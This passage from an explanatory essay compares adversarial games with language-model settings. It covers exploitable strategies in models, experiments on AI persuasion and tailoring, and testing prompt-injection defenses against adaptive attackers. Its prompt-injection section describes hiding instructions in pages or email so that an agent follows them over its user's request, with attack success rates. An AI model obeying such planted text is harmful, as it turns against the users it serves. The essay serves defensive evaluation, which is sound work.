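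A user could also choose a different model for each opponent, as StarCraft bots choose openings. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) tested this with ten models in five games. How well a model did depended heavily on the game and the opponent, but a bandit rule that learned which model to use did worse than always using the best single model. Rules designed for changing or hostile opponents did no better than one that assumed the opponent stayed the same.

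### Language models as targets

A language model may be easier to exploit than to turn into an exploiter. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six models in a game where each player has two choices and the best strategy is to randomize. One player, called Row, wins by matching the other, called Column. In one version, the prizes in dollars were:

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
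|---|---|---|
| Row plays top | Row 80, Column 10 | Row 10, Column 20 |
| Row plays bottom | Row 10, Column 20 | Row 20, Column 10 |

In equilibrium, Row plays top only half the time, even though the $80 prize makes top look attractive. Any other mixture would give Column a reason to favor one side. When the models could reason before answering, they chose top in 95% to 99.7% of their replies as Row in games with this ratio of prizes. Most people in an earlier experiment also chose top.

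If Row plays top 95% of the time, a Column player who knew this would always play right. Column would then earn $19.50 on average instead of the equilibrium $15, and Row would earn $10.50 instead of $18.75.

Without an outside source of random numbers, none of the models could reliably follow probabilities that Foster gave them. With one, they did much better at this task, but most remained exploitable in the game because they still chose the wrong probabilities. Similarly, a model that schedules inspection patrols without a random number generator may produce a predictable pattern.

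Foster adds that many users may rely on the same model, so what an opponent learns from one user's agent could help it against others. The same was true of copies of a commercial chess program.

### How much does tailoring add to persuasion?

The largest experiments suggest that a chatbot persuades people only slightly better when it knows their individual weak points.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 people in Britain talk with one of 19 language models about a political issue. With a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible, the models moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. The researchers then measured what various changes added:

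| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Choosing the most promising of at least 12 possible replies (open-source models) | 2.3 |
| Instructing the model to give facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Training a model with ten times as much computing | 1.6 |
| Tailoring the conversation to the person | 0.4 |

The researchers tried three kinds of tailoring. They told the model the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, trained models on conversations labeled with personal information, and used such information to select the replies most likely to persuade that person. No method added more than one point in any experiment. The average gain was probably real (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64 points) but only about a twentieth of the basic effect.

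Argyle et al. (2025) also found that tailored messages persuaded people little more than a single generic message did. All their approaches moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026).

AI can be very persuasive without much tailoring. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared language models with elite debaters, including four world champions. The models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and they beat the human persuaders on all ten issues and in nearly every group the researchers examined. This advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the models to the speed and message length of a human writer, which suggests that it came from supplying more information.

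Learning which approach suits each person helps little if the same approach works best on almost everyone, as UAlbertaBot's developers found with opponents in StarCraft.

The evidence is mixed on whether tailoring arguments to a person makes them more persuasive. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes three experiments in which tailoring appeared to be the most effective strategy, and a fourth, which included a control group without tailoring, in which it proved ineffective.

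Tailoring can also backfire. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), tailored appeals for donations raised more than generic ones in one study but not in another. In both studies, appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones, much as playing poker based on a wrong model of an opponent can do worse than equilibrium play.

Most of these experiments gave the model a description of the person and then tested one message or conversation, so it could not try different approaches on the same person over many conversations and keep whichever worked. A StarCraft bot would also have learned little about a rival from one game. But repeated persuasion would be harder to learn from than repeated games, because people rarely report exactly how far an argument moved them, and they may stop talking to a chatbot that keeps pressing them. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power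 of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most studies used generic messages, so there is less evidence about tailoring than about AI persuasion in general.

### Testing against an attacker who adapts

A defense can stop every known attack and still fail against a new one, as KataGo's did. Developers can miss this problem when they test a security system against a fixed list of attacks, because they don't see what happens when someone studies the system and looks for a way around it.

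Prompt injection provides a recent comparison. An attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other text that an AI agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them instead of its user's request. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defenses with fixed attacks and with attacks that adapted to each defense. For agents based on the small model Qwen3-4B, the highest success rate against each defense averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. For another small model, the average was 11.5 percentage points higher with adaptive attacks.

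Some of the defenses that did best against fixed attacks let through as many as half of the adaptive ones, so a developer who chose a defense by its score against fixed attacks could have chosen badly.

The true effect of adaptation may be smaller than these figures suggest. The researchers tested the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40, all taken from cases that were already vulnerable. With a sample that small, an attack that succeeds in half the cases has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way.

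*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) likewise argues that testing a defense against fixed attacks gives a useful baseline, but that a well-resourced attacker who knows about the defense will probably design attacks to get around it.

The description of a test should also include how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Success rates for single attempts are therefore most misleading when an attacker loses little by failing.

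### Where the comparison breaks down

Games have fixed rules, so a StarCraft bot can't invent a new unit or change how the winner is decided, however well it learns. Outside games, either side can add options that the model doesn't include. In Chile, an inspector who knew only about sales at the counter might not have expected vendors to freeze their illegal fish and sell it later. Dalvi and colleagues expected that filters would always need regular human attention because adversaries are resourceful and unpredictable.

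Defenders outside games also have goals besides beating the adversary. A spam filter that blocked every message would stop all spam but would be useless. When Dalvi and colleagues raised the penalty for blocking a legitimate message from 10 to 1,000 times the penalty for missing spam, the number of disguised spam messages their improved filter missed rose from 93 to 164.

Targets outside games may also change faster. The Go adversary trained against a fixed version of KataGo, but a mail service can update its filter during an attack. An attacker who needs a month to find a weakness gains little if the defender changes the system every week, unless the weakness survives the changes, as KataGo's weakness to ring attacks did.

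The biggest difference outside games may be that a defender can sometimes identify an attacker and stop them. A tournament bot that loses 40 games while exploring can still play the next one. But if each failed attempt carried a 10% chance of detection, and detection ended the attack, an attacker would have only a 1.5% chance of getting through 40 failures. Attackers would then rarely last long enough to learn by trial and error.

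Detection protects a system much less if attackers can share what they learn or can practice on a private copy of it. Banning one account doesn't remove a weakness that others already know about, and the defender may never see failed attempts on a private copy.
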